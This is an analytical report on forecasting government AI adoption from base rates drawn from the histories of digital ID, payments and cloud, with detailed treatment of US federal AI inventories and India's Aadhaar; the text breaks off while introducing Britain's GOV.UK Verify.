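# Forecasting AI Adoption in Government from the Adoption Histories of Digital ID, Payments and Cloud

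## What digital public infrastructure, adoption curves and base rates are

Digital public infrastructure (DPI) means shared digital systems on which governments and firms build their own services. The usual examples are systems that verify a person's identity, move money between accounts, and pass records between institutions. Some countries brought such a system to most of their people within a few years, while similar systems elsewhere stalled. To judge how fast artificial intelligence (AI) will enter state services, a forecaster can start with how long governments took to put earlier digital systems to work and how often the effort fell short.

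### Digital public infrastructure and its layers

The term "digital public infrastructure" (DPI) became popular in the last decade, according to Sankritik and Shetty's *Digital Public Infrastructure*, a background paper for the World Bank's 2025 World Development Report, and definitions still vary. Ministers of the G20, a forum of the world's large economies, agreed on a common description in August 2023. Their *Outcome Document and Chair's Statement* describes DPI as a set of shared digital systems that should be secure and interoperable (able to work with other systems) and that give people fair access to services across a whole society. The ministers left countries free to adapt the idea and to call it something else.

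*Digital Public Infrastructure and Development* (Clark, Marin and colleagues, 2025) gives the World Bank's more practical definition, in which DPI is a layer of software between basic infrastructure (internet connections, data centres and cloud computing) and the applications people open, such as a tax portal or an online clinic. "Public" refers to public benefit, so the state need not own or run the system. In India, a non-profit company whose owners include banks and payment firms runs the Unified Payments Interface (UPI), the country's instant payment system. In Brazil, the central bank developed the equivalent, Pix.

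Most definitions name the same three layers:

- Identity. A digital identity system lets people prove who they are, online or in person. Someone opening a bank account can confirm their name and age with a digital ID instead of paper documents. India's Aadhaar, a number that a fingerprint or iris scan can confirm, is the best-known system.
- Payments. An instant payment system moves money between accounts at different providers within seconds, at any hour. A customer at a market stall in Brazil can scan the seller's code with a phone, and Pix moves the money while both of them wait.
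- Data exchange. These systems let one institution fetch a record that another already holds, so that a person registering a business does not have to carry certificates between offices. Estonia's X-Road is the usual example.

The number of countries with these systems depends on how strictly the systems are defined. For the *2025 State of Digital Public Infrastructure Report*, Fetter, Rao and Eaves (2025) searched public sources on 210 countries for University College London. One hundred countries claimed to have a working digital ID. Ninety of those systems had some way to authenticate a person, and 64 also had uses in at least two sectors. Using similar tests, the researchers counted 97 countries with a payment system and 103 with a data exchange system.

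Adoption figures can differ several-fold depending on the definition used. Fetter and colleagues found qualifying payment systems in 15 of 51 lower-middle-income countries (29 per cent). The World Bank's *Global Digital Public Infrastructure Program* (2026) puts the share of such countries with "fast, inclusive" payment systems at 8 per cent. Both figures may be right, since inclusiveness is a hard test to pass. A forecast that uses either figure therefore has to use the same definition.

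### Mobile money and government cloud

Two further technologies fit the definition only loosely and are still worth having in the comparison.

Mobile money lets people store and send money through an account on their phone, usually without a bank. A telephone company typically runs it as a business, and it may not be open to competitors, so many such systems would not qualify as DPI under the World Bank's criteria. But Fetter and colleagues include 26 mobile money systems in their survey of payments, and Sankritik and Shetty treat Kenya's M-Pesa as one of their three leading examples of DPI. Mobile money does much the same job as an instant payment system but has mostly had to win users without government backing, so its record helps forecasters separate the effect of state backing from the effect of demand.

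Government cloud means computing services, run by the state or bought from vendors, that many agencies share in place of their own data centres. Clark and colleagues treat cloud computing as something DPI depends on, and group it with AI as a "technology enabler" of DPI. By their classification, government cloud is more closely related to AI than identity or payment systems are. Citizens never sign up for government cloud, and mostly do not know it is there. It is adopted by agencies, which have budgets, security rules and old software that they cannot easily replace. An agency that wants to use AI faces the same constraints.

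These comparisons also differ in what drove adoption. In state-led diffusion, a technology spreads mainly because the government provides it, requires it, sets a deadline for it or buys it. In market-led diffusion, it spreads mainly through firms and individual users' choices. Real cases often mix the two. Sankritik and Shetty say that private institutions entirely manage most successful DPI, while governments usually lead its adoption. The claim about management seems too strong, since state bodies run Aadhaar and Pix, two of their main examples. The point about adoption is more useful, because the body that operates a system can differ from the one that drives its spread, and the driver matters more for a forecast.

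### Adoption curves, reach and use

An adoption curve plots the share of possible adopters that have adopted against time. It is often S-shaped. Growth is slow at first. Few shops accept a new payment system, for example, because few customers have it, and few customers want it because few shops accept it. If enough people join anyway, each new user makes the system more attractive to others, and growth begins to sustain itself. This is called take-off, or ignition in the literature on mobile money. Growth later slows as fewer people remain who are able and willing to join, and the curve flattens at a ceiling, which may be well below 100 per cent, for instance where many people have no phone.

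Not every system completes the S-curve. Some never take off, and their adoption stays low. In the early years a slow start looks the same as a failure, so it is hard to judge a technology from its pilots.

An adoption curve for the same technology can also look very different depending on whether it counts people, agencies or countries. Once a single ministry launches a digital ID, its country counts as an adopter, though the share of people using the ID may still be near zero.

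Reach also differs from use. Reach is the share of people, agencies or countries that have a system, and use is how much those that have it rely on it, measured for example by transactions per person or the share of cases handled. Sankritik and Shetty report that India had issued 1.419 billion Aadhaar numbers by May 2025, close to the size of its population, so reach was nearly complete. In January 2025 people authenticated themselves with Aadhaar 2.84 billion times, an average of about two per number, but many holders may not have used it at all that month.

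Fetter and colleagues warn that official adoption figures, especially for identity systems, often come from the agencies themselves and can hide the people a system excludes. They recommend measuring adoption by institutions separately from adoption by the population. The same care applies to AI in government, where an agency may hold licences for an AI assistant that its staff seldom open. It would still count as an adopter in a survey that covers only whether agencies "have AI".

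### The outside view

A base rate is how often, or how fast, something happened in a group of comparable past cases, called the reference class. The argument for starting a forecast from the base rate comes from psychology.

In *Intuitive Prediction*, a report for the US Department of Defense, Kahneman and Tversky (1977) distinguished singular information, which is evidence about the case in hand, from distributional information, or base-rate data, which is knowledge of how similar cases turned out. A publisher predicting the sales of a new novel has singular information about its author and plot, and distributional information about how novels usually sell. They concluded that people rely mostly on singular information, even when it is thin and unreliable.

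They used this to explain the planning fallacy, the habit of underestimating how long one's own projects will take. A planner thinks through the steps of the project and finds each one manageable. A late delivery, a strike or a month of bad weather is each unlikely, but the chance that at least one of many unlikely things will happen can be high, and people judge that chance badly by intuition. They proposed setting the details aside for a moment and asking how long such projects usually take. They later called this the outside view, and called reasoning from the details of the case the inside view.

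In *Beware the 'inside view'*, Kahneman recalls seeing the difference in his own work. In the 1970s he led a team writing a school textbook on judgment and decision making in Israel. After about a year he asked each member to estimate in writing how long the draft would take to finish, and the answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked the team's curriculum expert, who had given one of those estimates himself, how similar teams had fared. The expert said that about 40 per cent had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. He rated their own team slightly below average. The team carried on and finished eight years later. By then the ministry had lost interest, and no school used the book.

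Kahneman calls the accuracy of that outside view a fluke and does not offer it as proof. He claims only that a well-chosen reference class shows roughly where the answer lies, and that the forecaster should start there and then adjust for what is special about the case.

How far to adjust a forecast from the base rate depends on how predictable such outcomes are. Kahneman and Tversky give the example of an editor who finds a manuscript better than 95 per cent of those he has read and therefore expects its sales to be in the top 5 per cent. His forecast is too high because first impressions predict sales poorly. It should lie between the average for such books and the figure his impression suggests, and the weaker the link between impressions and sales, the closer it should be to the average. Similar reasoning applies to a ministry with one impressive AI pilot.

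Kahneman and Tversky presented their procedure as a suggestion for better practice, and said that nobody had yet evaluated it systematically.

### Reference class forecasting for public projects

The planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg turned the idea into a routine for governments. His *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2006) begins with the record of transport projects. Rail projects cost on average 44.7 per cent more than forecast, and roads 20.4 per cent more. Rail passenger traffic, the nearest thing in his data to adoption, fell short of forecasts by 51.4 per cent on average. Cost forecasts had not improved in 70 years.

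He argues that if poor data or crude models were to blame, forecasts would err in both directions and improve over time, but they did neither. He blames optimism bias, which is honest self-deception, and strategic misrepresentation, where promoters distort the figures to get a project approved. Both seem likely in forecasts of government AI, because the ministry announcing a programme and the vendor selling to it each have reasons to promise fast adoption.

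Reference class forecasting is his way round both, and it has three steps:

1. Identify a class of similar past projects. It must be broad enough to support statistics and narrow enough to be truly comparable.
2. Establish how the outcomes in that class were distributed, from credible data on enough projects.
3. Place the new project in that distribution to find its most likely outcome.

Compared with a conventional forecast, a reference class forecast usually has a best guess closer to the average of the class and a wider range of plausible outcomes, matching the range seen in the class. *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects* (2017) explains that the method starts by assuming the new project will do no better or worse than its predecessors. Forecasters make any adjustments afterwards. According to *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013),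 the hardest and slowest part is finding good past projects with valid data.

The UK Department for Transport and the Treasury adopted reference class forecasting for large transport projects in the summer of 2004. Flyvbjerg's evidence that forecasts had gone wrong is strong, but in 2006 his evidence that the method corrects them was weaker, because it came mainly from psychological experiments. In one, new college students who had first compared their entrance scores with those of their peers rated their prospects 20 per cent lower than students who had not, but were still overconfident. None of the several hundred transport forecasts Flyvbjerg had reviewed was a reference class forecast, so he had no track record to inspect.

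### Why AI in state services needs base rates

Earlier government systems may provide a reference class for AI, even though none was much like it, if forecasters choose a quantity that can be compared across them. Kahneman and Tversky accepted that some questions are nearly unique, such as when leukaemia would be cured, and suggested changing the quantity being forecast in such cases. For example, one can compare the percentages by which two unrelated products went over budget, even when their development costs are hard to compare. A chatbot in a benefits office has little in common with a national ID card, but one can measure how many years each took from launch to regular use by half of those eligible, and what share of such systems never got that far.

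Flyvbjerg argues that the outside view helps most with work an organisation has never attempted before, since optimism is likely to be greatest there. He also concedes that a reference class is harder to find for unfamiliar technologies, and that precedent may fail to predict outcomes more extreme than any on record. AI could be such a case. Nagar and Eaves (2024), in *Interactions Between Artificial Intelligence and Digital Public Infrastructure*, call AI a general-purpose technology, like electricity, whereas DPI applies existing digital technologies to particular functions. A technology with that many uses may not follow a single adoption curve. But they also note that old government software obstructs AI too, which is one reason to expect some of the earlier delays to recur.

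Nandan Nilekani, who headed the agency that built Aadhaar, already draws on India's experience with digital public infrastructure when he discusses in public how AI should spread. But India is a single case, and people cite it largely because its systems grew so large. A base rate must also include countries where similar systems failed to spread.

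## Defining AI adoption in state services and measuring where it stands

Forecasters need to decide what counts as adoption before they can say how fast governments will adopt AI. Adoption could mean a ministry trying out one chatbot or a tax office using software to settle most returns. The histories of digital ID, payments and cloud would suggest very different timelines for the two.

### Five outcomes a forecast could target

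These outcomes run roughly from the easiest to reach to the hardest:

1. National use. A government uses AI somewhere in its work.
2. Agency deployment. A particular agency has at least one AI use in operation, beyond plans and trials.
3. Weekly staff use. A given share of public servants use AI at work every week.
4. Share of cases. AI handles a given share of the cases in a service, such as benefit claims or residents' enquiries.
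5. Unreviewed decisions. AI decides cases, and no official checks a decision before it takes effect.

National use and agency deployment measure AI's reach, while weekly staff use and the share of cases measure how much it is used. Unreviewed decisions depend on how much authority officials are willing to hand over. Governments do not have to reach these outcomes in order. For example, a city could let a chatbot answer most enquiries from residents while few of its staff ever open an AI tool.

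The same government can look advanced on one measure of AI adoption and far behind on another. In FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, an official at the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) says that more than three-quarters of the large federal agencies gave at least 10,000 employees a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Copilot in 2025. Yet Smart Cities Dive reported that in the last quarter of that year only 21 per cent of US public-sector employees told the polling firm Gallup that they used AI daily or several times a week. Gallup's figure covers state as well as federal workers, but that difference alone cannot explain so wide a gap.

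### National use

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of 38 mostly rich countries, asks its members where in government they use AI. Its *Digital Government Outlook 2026* (2026) reports the latest answers.

| Area of government | Countries using AI, 2023 | Countries using AI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Internal processes | 23 of 33 (70%) | 31 of 36 (86%) |
| Public services | 22 of 33 (67%) | 27 of 36 (75%) |
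| Policymaking | 11 of 33 (33%) | 13 of 36 (36%) |
| Oversight and accountability | Not measured | 12 of 36 (33%) |

Thirty-five of the 36 countries use AI in at least one of these areas, so a forecaster learns little by asking whether OECD governments will use AI at all. Only seven use it in all four areas, so forecasting how many areas each country will cover is still useful.

The change between the two surveys is hard to interpret because the 2025 figures include Greece, Slovakia and Switzerland, which the 2023 figures do not. Among the original 33 countries, the number using AI in internal processes rose from 23 to 28 if all three added countries use it, and from 23 to 31 if none does. By the same reasoning, the number using AI in public services rose by between two and five among the original 33, a small change from which to infer a trend.

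The answers labeled "2025" describe 2023 and 2024, so they miss whatever governments started after that. The United States and Germany did not take part. As with digital ID, a country counts as a user if it has a single application.

### Agency deployment in the United States

The United States is missing from the OECD's survey but keeps the most detailed public record of what its agencies do with AI. Each year OMB, which oversees federal agencies on the president's behalf, collects an inventory of their AI uses. Its rules for the latest round are in OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025). A use case is a specific scenario in which an agency designs, develops, buys or uses AI for its work, and each one has a stage:

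- Pre-deployment means that the agency is still developing or buying the system.
- Pilot means a limited test.
- Deployed means that the agency is actively authorising or using the system.
- Retired means that the agency listed the use last year and has since stopped it. It has to list the use once more before dropping it.

The total counts each use once, so a plan to buy a translation tool adds as much to it as a system that screens every claim an agency receives.

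US federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI for 2025. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that 41 agencies had documented uses, up from 21 in 2023, and that five large agencies accounted for over half of all uses. The 11 small agencies that reported had a total of 60 uses. Of the uses whose stage is known, nearly 60 per cent were still in pilot or pre-deployment.

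Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) reports that 1,818 of the 3,611 uses in the same inventory, about half, "have been deployed or piloted". This makes adoption look much further along than it does in Brookings's analysis, which groups pilots with unfinished work. Neither grouping is wrong, but a forecaster who wants to know about agency deployment should leave pilots out, since many pilots of earlier systems went no further.

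The Department of Health and Human Services had the longest list of AI uses in 2024, with 271. According to *Three Quick Points about the 2024 HHS AI Use Case Inventory*, 104 of them (38 per cent) were in operation, 35 were in testing, 116 were still at the idea, purchase or development stage, and 16 were retired.

### Why one inventory gives two growth rates

Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* puts growth in use cases over 2024 at 105 per cent, while Brookings puts it at 69 per cent. Both use the same 2025 total of 3,611, so the difference comes entirely from their totals for 2024.

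Agencies had to file their 2024 inventories by 16 December 2024. A copy of OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2024) from the next day lists 1,757 uses from 37 agencies. By 23 January 2025, the total had risen to 2,133 uses from 41 agencies. The entire increase came from four agencies that filed late, the Department of Justice (240 uses), the Department of Transportation (66), the Department of Education (54) and the National Credit Union Administration (16).

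So the 105 per cent figure compares a complete list for 2025 with an incomplete list for 2024, and 69 per cent is the better number. Agency counts for 2025 also differ, with Government Executive reporting 56 submitting agencies and Brookings reporting 41 with documented uses. Agencies that use no AI must also notify OMB, which may explain the gap.

### What reporting rules do to the count

Changes in reporting account for a good deal of even the 69 per cent. NASA listed 18 AI uses in 2024 and 425 in 2025, but its spokeswoman told FedScoop that neither its strategy nor its actual use of AI had changed much. She said the increase came from fuller reporting, including research uses that NASA had previously left out.

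The rules on research show how this could happen. In 2024 OMB told agencies to leave out research and development, except for systems that influenced decisions about individuals or had an approved route into operations. For 2025 it excluded only basic and applied research, and required agencies to list research meant to produce an AI application for their own use. This reversed an earlier clarification of the research rule. Officials at NASA and the Department of Energy told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, that the clarification had lowered their totals in 2024.

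Without NASA, the total rose 51 per cent, from 2,115 to 3,186. The Department of Energy's count rose from 79 uses to 340, and it has changed with the research rules before. Excluding both agencies, growth was 40 per cent. That is still fast, and it may understate growth if some of Energy's increase was real, but it is well under half of the 105 per cent that made the headlines.

Other rules lower the count. OMB lets agencies report 20 common uses collectively. These include drafting documents, summarising long reports, transcribing meetings and generating code, which are probably what most officials use AI for. An agency where 10,000 people draft letters with a chatbot can report that as a single entry. The inventory also leaves out the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies, and Brookings notes that it does not cover AI deployed through the Department of Government Efficiency,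 the Trump administration's cost-cutting team.

Some agencies report late or incompletely. The Small Business Administration published its first inventory in March 2026, two months after the deadline, according to *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (Bracken, 2026). In September its inspector general pointed out that the inventory omitted a pilot for detecting fraud in pandemic loans. The agency had signed a contract for the pilot with the software company Palantir in January.

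The inventory's most serious flaw for estimating a base rate is that nobody can reliably track a use from one year to the next, because some agencies do not keep a permanent identifier for each use. Matching by agency and name, Brookings found just over 1,000 of the 2024 uses, about half of them, in the 2025 list. The rest may have stopped, merged or changed names. Forecasters therefore cannot yet use the inventory to work out what share of AI pilots reach operation or how long that takes, the two measures they would most like to compare with earlier systems.

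### Generative AI in the same inventories

For *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025), GAO went through the inventories of 11 agencies and confirmed with each agency which uses involved generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content on request. It found 32 such uses in 2023 and 282 in 2024. Total AI uses at those agencies rose from 571 to 1,110 over the same year, so generative AI's share grew from about 6 per cent to 25 per cent.

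The confirmation step makes these figures more trustworthy than a keyword search would. But GAO chose agencies that had reported generative AI in 2023 or 2024, which leaves out those that had none, so growth across the whole government was probably slower. Much of the increase also came from planned uses. Of the 282 uses, 84 had only been written down as a need, and 75 were being bought or developed.

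### Registers in Europe

European governments also publish lists, and the OECD gives recent totals for three. The Dutch register contains over 1,300 algorithms. The United Kingdom's register, in which public bodies must disclose the algorithmic tools they use in decision-making, has 131 records. Estonia lists almost 170 AI uses at nearly 60 institutions.

The Dutch and British lists do not show that the Dutch state uses ten times as much AI, because the Dutch list covers algorithms, many of which may not be AI, while the British list concerns decisions. Only three OECD countries, Australia, Canada and Estonia, require agencies to contribute to a central list of AI uses, and ten more have a voluntary one. The remaining countries have no official list that a forecaster could use to count the agencies that have deployed AI.

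### Weekly staff use

Survey estimates of the share of public servants who use AI range from about a third to over 70 per cent, depending on who ran the survey, who was surveyed and what counted as use.

Gallup's figures are the most useful because it has asked workers comparable questions over several years. The share of US public-sector employees who use AI at least a few times a year rose from 17 per cent in the second quarter of 2023 to 43 per cent in the last quarter of 2025. The share who use it daily or several times a week rose from 10 to 21 per cent. Frequent users fell from about three-fifths of all users to about half, because occasional use grew faster.

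InnovateUS, a non-profit that trains American public servants, found less experience with AI when it surveyed people starting its courses, collecting 106,300 responses between June 2024 and May 2026. It found that 51 per cent had never used generative AI and another 14 per cent had used it only outside work (Blake, 2026, *51% of Public Workers New to AI, InnovateUS Reports*). Among those who did not use it, 28 per cent said it did not apply to their job, 23 per cent did not know how, and 19 per cent were unsure whether they were allowed to.

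The sample is very large, but it consists of people who took a course. They may have enrolled because they knew less about AI than their colleagues, or because they were keener on it. The survey also pools two years in which use was rising quickly, so it is a poor guide to the level of use at the end of that period. Rainie and Porumbescu, who present the findings in Reboot Democracy's *From Curiosity to Capability*, say the bigger question is whether training changes everyday work.

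ITIF's *Over 70% of Public Servants Worldwide Use AI* (2026) reports a survey of 3,335 public servants in ten countries. Only 18 per cent of them thought governments were using AI effectively. Google, which sells AI to governments, sponsored the survey, and "use" can mean anything from daily to occasional use.

Individual agencies can be well ahead of these averages. The Office of Personnel Management, which handles human resources for the federal government, listed two AI uses in its 2024 inventory. *OPM to Expand AI Use Following OneGov OpenAI Agreement* (Jamison, 2026) reports that more than 70 per cent of the agency's staff were using large language models, the technology behind chatbots, in September 2026. Some of the difference is growth over 21 months, but the agency could have reached the same level of staff use while adding only a line or two to its inventory.

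Licence counts, such as the estimates in the Department of Energy's *DOE AI Use Case Inventory*, can overstate or understate AI use when they are used instead of surveys. *Using it, not trusting it* (O'Sullivan, 2026) describes a survey of 130 public-sector staff in Scotland, in which 52 per cent used their employer's approved tools at least weekly. Another 15 per cent had access to such tools but chose not to use them, and 21 per cent used personal, unapproved tools for work at least occasionally, which licence counts would miss. The sample is too small to represent Scotland, but any large employer is likely to have some staff in each group.

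### Share of cases and unreviewed decisions

Evidence is scarce where AI would matter most to the public. The OECD gives one example of the share of cases involving AI, reporting that Iceland's chatbot, Askur, "addresses 90% of citizen correspondence" on the government's central website. A forecaster would want to know whether "addresses" means that the chatbot solved the person's problem or only replied first.

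Few governments collect the data needed to produce such figures. Only 10 of 36 OECD countries report having studied the impact of any AI use, financial or otherwise, before or after launch. Half say they base decisions to adopt AI on evidence of likely savings, so some of them must be relying on evidence from elsewhere or on expectations.

The share of an agency's AI use cases that serve a given purpose can easily be mistaken for the share of its casework that involves AI. Brookings reports that 52 per cent of the AI uses at the US Social Security Administration, or 17 entries on a list, support service delivery and benefits processing. That percentage would be the same whether AI were involved in nearly every claim at the agency or hardly any.

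The US inventory has no direct count of unreviewed decisions. The closest category is "high-impact" uses, where AI output is the principal basis for a decision or action with serious effects. Agencies listed 445 of these in 2025, or 12 per cent of the total. In 2024 they listed 351, or 16 per cent, under a wider equivalent category that also included AI that significantly influenced an outcome.

The 445 high-impact uses do not measure how many decisions go unreviewed. An official may still check every result from a high-impact system, and an agency may automate minor decisions that fall outside the category. Agencies also have some freedom in applying the label. Brookings found that 32 uses lost their high-risk status between 2024 and 2025, more than half of them on the ground that AI was not the principal basis for the decision. Managers at the Small Business Administration told their inspector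 general that the fraud pilot, which could flag loans as fraudulent, was not high-impact, but the inspector general disagreed.

### A checklist for a question that will resolve

A good forecast question is one that two people who disagree today would settle in the same way on the closing date. For AI in government, that means checking the following before making any estimate:

- Choose one of the five outcomes and define it. "Deployed" should say whether pilots count, and "use" should come with a frequency, such as daily or several times a week.
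- Check that the answer is still open. National use in the OECD has reached 35 of 36 countries.
- Check that someone publishes the answer. For the share of cases this may mean choosing a particular service whose operator already reports it.
- Fix the group. Name the countries or agencies, and count only those present at both dates.
- Name the source, the edition and the day on which to read it. One month's difference changed the US total for 2024 by 376 uses.
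- Use the period that the data describe, which may be a year or two before the date on the cover.
- Say what happens if the rules change or the publisher stops. The question can become void, or move to a second source named in advance.

The question "Will US agencies adopt AI quickly?" fails nearly all of these tests. A version that passes might read: "Will the US federal inventory for 2027, as OMB shows it on 30 June 2028, list at least twice as many deployed uses as the final inventory for 2025? Only agencies that appear in both inventories count, and NASA and the Department of Energy are excluded. The question is void if OMB has not published a 2027 inventory by that date or has changed its definition of 'deployed'."

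## National identity systems: fast enrolment, slower use

A government can issue identity numbers much faster than it can build services that check them, so national identity systems give forecasters their clearest record of the difference between reach and use. India's Aadhaar, the largest and best documented, enrolled half the population in under four years, but people took several more years to use it much. Five European and African systems show how much the results of similar projects can vary.

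### Aadhaar's enrolment

The Indian government created the Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI) in January 2009 to give every resident a 12-digit number. The authority stores each adult's ten fingerprints, two iris scans and photograph with the number. It issued the first number on 29 September 2010 in Tembhli, a village in Maharashtra.

A year later, UIDAI (2011) reported that more than 100 million people had enrolled, but that it had generated only 37.5 million Aadhaar numbers. By January 2013 it had issued over 260 million, according to IndiaSpend's *260 Million Aadhaars And Counting*. It issued the billionth on 4 April 2016. By then 93 per cent of adults had a number, but only 20 per cent of children under five did, according to Sahoo's *Aadhaar enrolment crosses 1 billion mark in India*.

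In 2011 the authority was aiming for 600 million numbers by 2014, and it met that target. The tables in UIDAI's *Annual Report 2024-25* (2025) show 610 million by the end of March 2014. Sahoo's percentages imply a population of about 1.24 billion, so half of all Indians had a number by about April 2014, just over three and a half years after launch.

Enrolment then followed the usual S-curve. Annual enrolment peaked at 298 million new numbers in the year to March 2014 and had fallen to 22 million in the year to March 2025, when most new holders were children.

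About 1.42 billion Aadhaar numbers had been issued by August 2025, but that total includes people who have since died. The Ministry of Electronics & IT's *Aadhaar is the world's largest biometric identity system* (2026) puts the number of living holders at about 1.34 billion. Even that may be too high, since UIDAI often does not learn of a death unless the family reports it.

Enrolment also varied widely between states. *State of Aadhaar* (Totapally, Sonderegger and colleagues, 2019) surveyed nearly 148,000 households and found that 95 per cent of adults had an Aadhaar number. In Assam, where disputes over legal residency held up enrolment, only 10 per cent of residents had one.

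### What drove enrolment

The authority signed agreements with "registrars", mainly state governments, banks and other public bodies, to do most of the enrolling. Registrars could hire private agencies for the work. The Ministry of Planning told parliament that registrars received 50 rupees for each number generated before April 2012 and 40 rupees after that. State governments received another 100 rupees for each resident below the poverty line.

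Registrars therefore had a reason to enrol as many people as they could, and to reach the poor. Within a year of the launch they had taken on 75 agencies and more than 70,000 certified operators, and by April 2016 there were 376,543 operators. The project had cost about 21.5 billion rupees by January 2013, or roughly 83 rupees per ID number.

Supporters often also credit the fast growth to biometrics, which they say let people without papers enrol. The rules allow this in part. For example, a child without documents can enrol if a parent who enrolled with a full set of documents vouches for the child and proves the relationship. But there is little evidence that this drove enrolment. *The Aadhaar Paradox* (Trikanad, 2026) puts the share of people who enrolled without prior documents at about 0.01 per cent. In the 2019 survey, 8 per cent of people said that Aadhaar was their first ID of any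 kind. The two figures probably measure different things, but by either one the great majority already had some other proof of identity. Missing papers also kept some people out. About 30 per cent of homeless people had no Aadhaar, and two-thirds of those had no other ID.

Linking Aadhaar to subsidies probably mattered more, especially after 2014. In January 2013 the government was paying benefits through Aadhaar in only about 20 districts. By March 2016 it had linked Aadhaar to 71 per cent of cooking-gas connections, 60 per cent of job cards under the rural employment scheme and 45 per cent of ration cards. Half the population had a number by spring 2014, so these links explain the second half of enrolment better than the first. Some people may have enrolled earlier because they expected to need a number.

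The Aadhaar Act gave the system a legal basis and let the government require Aadhaar for welfare benefits. The government published the Act as law on 26 March 2016, only nine days before the authority issued the billionth number, so the Act cannot explain the first billion enrolments. Its effect is easier to see in how often people used their Aadhaar numbers.

### From holding a number to using it

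An authentication checks a person's details against the central database. In the simpler kind, a ration shop sends a number and a fingerprint, and the database returns "yes" or "no". In e-KYC (electronic "know your customer"), a bank or phone company also receives the person's name, address and other details. The authority launched fingerprint checks in February 2012 and e-KYC in May 2013.

The table combines both kinds, using the yearly totals in the authority's annual report. Years run from April to March.

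| Year | Numbers issued by year end (millions) | Authentications per day (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | 312 | 0.007 |
| 2013–14 | 610 | 0.2 |
| 2015–16 | 999 | 3 |
| 2017–18 | 1,207 | 35 |
| 2018–19 | 1,236 | 30 |
| 2020–21 | 1,290 | 39 |
| 2022–23 | 1,367 | 63 |
| 2024–25 | 1,418 | 74 |

When Aadhaar reached half the population, in spring 2014, the system was running about one authentication per number every nine years. In 2024–25 it ran one every 19 days. Enrolment reached half its 2025 level about four years after launch, while authentication took about ten years to reach half its 2024–25 level. The gap will widen if use keeps growing.

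Aadhaar use has also fallen at times, although the total number of Aadhaar numbers issued can only rise. On 26 September 2018 the Supreme Court upheld Aadhaar for welfare benefits but struck down the rules requiring people to link it to bank accounts and mobile phones, as well as the section that let private companies demand authentication. The Comptroller and Auditor General of India's *Functioning of Unique Identification Authority of India* describes the ruling in detail. Yearly e-KYC checks fell from 3.8 billion in 2017–18 to 0.9 billion in 2019–20, and did not pass their earlier peak until 2023–24. Not all of that fall was due to the ruling, since the 2017 order to link phones had probably caused a one-off rush of checks.

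In 2019 the government amended the law to let people use Aadhaar voluntarily to open a bank account or get a SIM card. But more than half of those who showed Aadhaar for either purpose told Totapally and colleagues that the provider would accept nothing else.

Counts of authentications leave out the use of Aadhaar as a paper document. In the same survey, 68 per cent of holders had used Aadhaar in the previous three months. Eighty-four per cent had at some time shown the card and 72 per cent had handed over a photocopy, while only 43 per cent had ever given a fingerprint. More than eight years after launch, people still used a system built for digital checks largely as an ordinary identity card.

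Official figures for daily use also disagree. The authority's chairperson gives an average of 96 million authentications a day for 2024–25, but the tables in the same report average about 74 million. UIDAI's *Authentication Dashboard* (2026) shows 177.6 billion authentications to date. If that total includes both kinds, the daily average since March 2025 has been between 70 and 81 million. However, IANS's *UIDAI prepares Aadhaar infrastructure for 300 million daily authentications* (2026) reports about 100 million a day in September 2026.

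Aadhaar authentications can grow without more people choosing to use the system. *Aadhaar biometrics rule for subsidies effectively makes India's digital ID mandatory* (Burt, 2026) reports that India requires a biometric check for each refill of subsidised cooking gas from 1 October 2026. Rules like this add to the daily count of authentications.

### Failed checks and lost benefits

Some authentications fail because manual work or age has worn down a person's fingerprints, or because the reader or the connection does not work. In 2018 the authority's chief executive told the Supreme Court that 88 per cent of authentications for government services succeeded, down from 96.4 per cent in 2013. Biometric Update's *Aadhaar authentication rate falls to 88 percent* adds that the authority counted a check as successful even if it took several attempts on the same day. The rate may have fallen because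 the early checks involved few people and later ones reached many more labourers and older people. Success rates in AI pilots could likewise be higher than the rates in wider use.

People can still receive a benefit after a failed check, because officials can confirm their identity by other means. Totapally and colleagues asked people who receive subsidised food about their most recent attempt to collect it. For 3.2 per cent, the biometric check failed but the shop gave them their rations anyway, and another 1.5 per cent received nothing. By the survey's estimate, 330 million people regularly gave biometrics for rations, so 1.5 per cent would be about 5 million.

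The survey also found that 0.8 per cent of people had completely lost a major welfare benefit because of problems with Aadhaar, and 3.3 per cent had lost one for other reasons. Problems with Aadhaar therefore caused about a fifth of these losses. These figures are self-reported, and some people may not have known why their benefit stopped.

*Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2025) provides stronger evidence, from large randomised and natural experiments with stricter biometric checks in India's largest welfare programme. Corruption fell, but between 1.5 and 2 million legitimate recipients lost their benefits at some point during the reforms. A count of authentications would have shown growth but neither of these effects.

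The law requires agencies to offer another means of identification when an Aadhaar check fails, but the government has not measured well how many genuine recipients lose benefits anyway. Biometric Update's *High rates of Aadhaar biometric verification failure leads to UIDAI scrutiny* reports that in July 2025 members of parliament's Public Accounts Committee warned that failed scans were blocking access to food and work. The next month, a member of parliament asked whether any survey had counted the genuine recipients who lost benefits this way. The reply from the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, *Issues in Biometric Verification of Aadhaar Cards* (2025), lists remedies such as face recognition but cites no survey.

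Banerjee (2026) argues in *Aadhaar's Success Story Deserves a Closer Look* that the evidence for the system's technical and financial claims is weaker than its reputation abroad suggests. This criticism does not undermine the enrolment figures, but it is a reason not to treat them as proof that the system worked well.

### Britain and Germany: low use for different reasons

The British government also paid others to enrol people, with a very different result. GOV.UK Verify, which went live in May 2016 after a public trial, let people prove their identity online to use government services. Private companies checked users' identities, and the government paid them for the people they signed up. The target was 25 million users by 2020.

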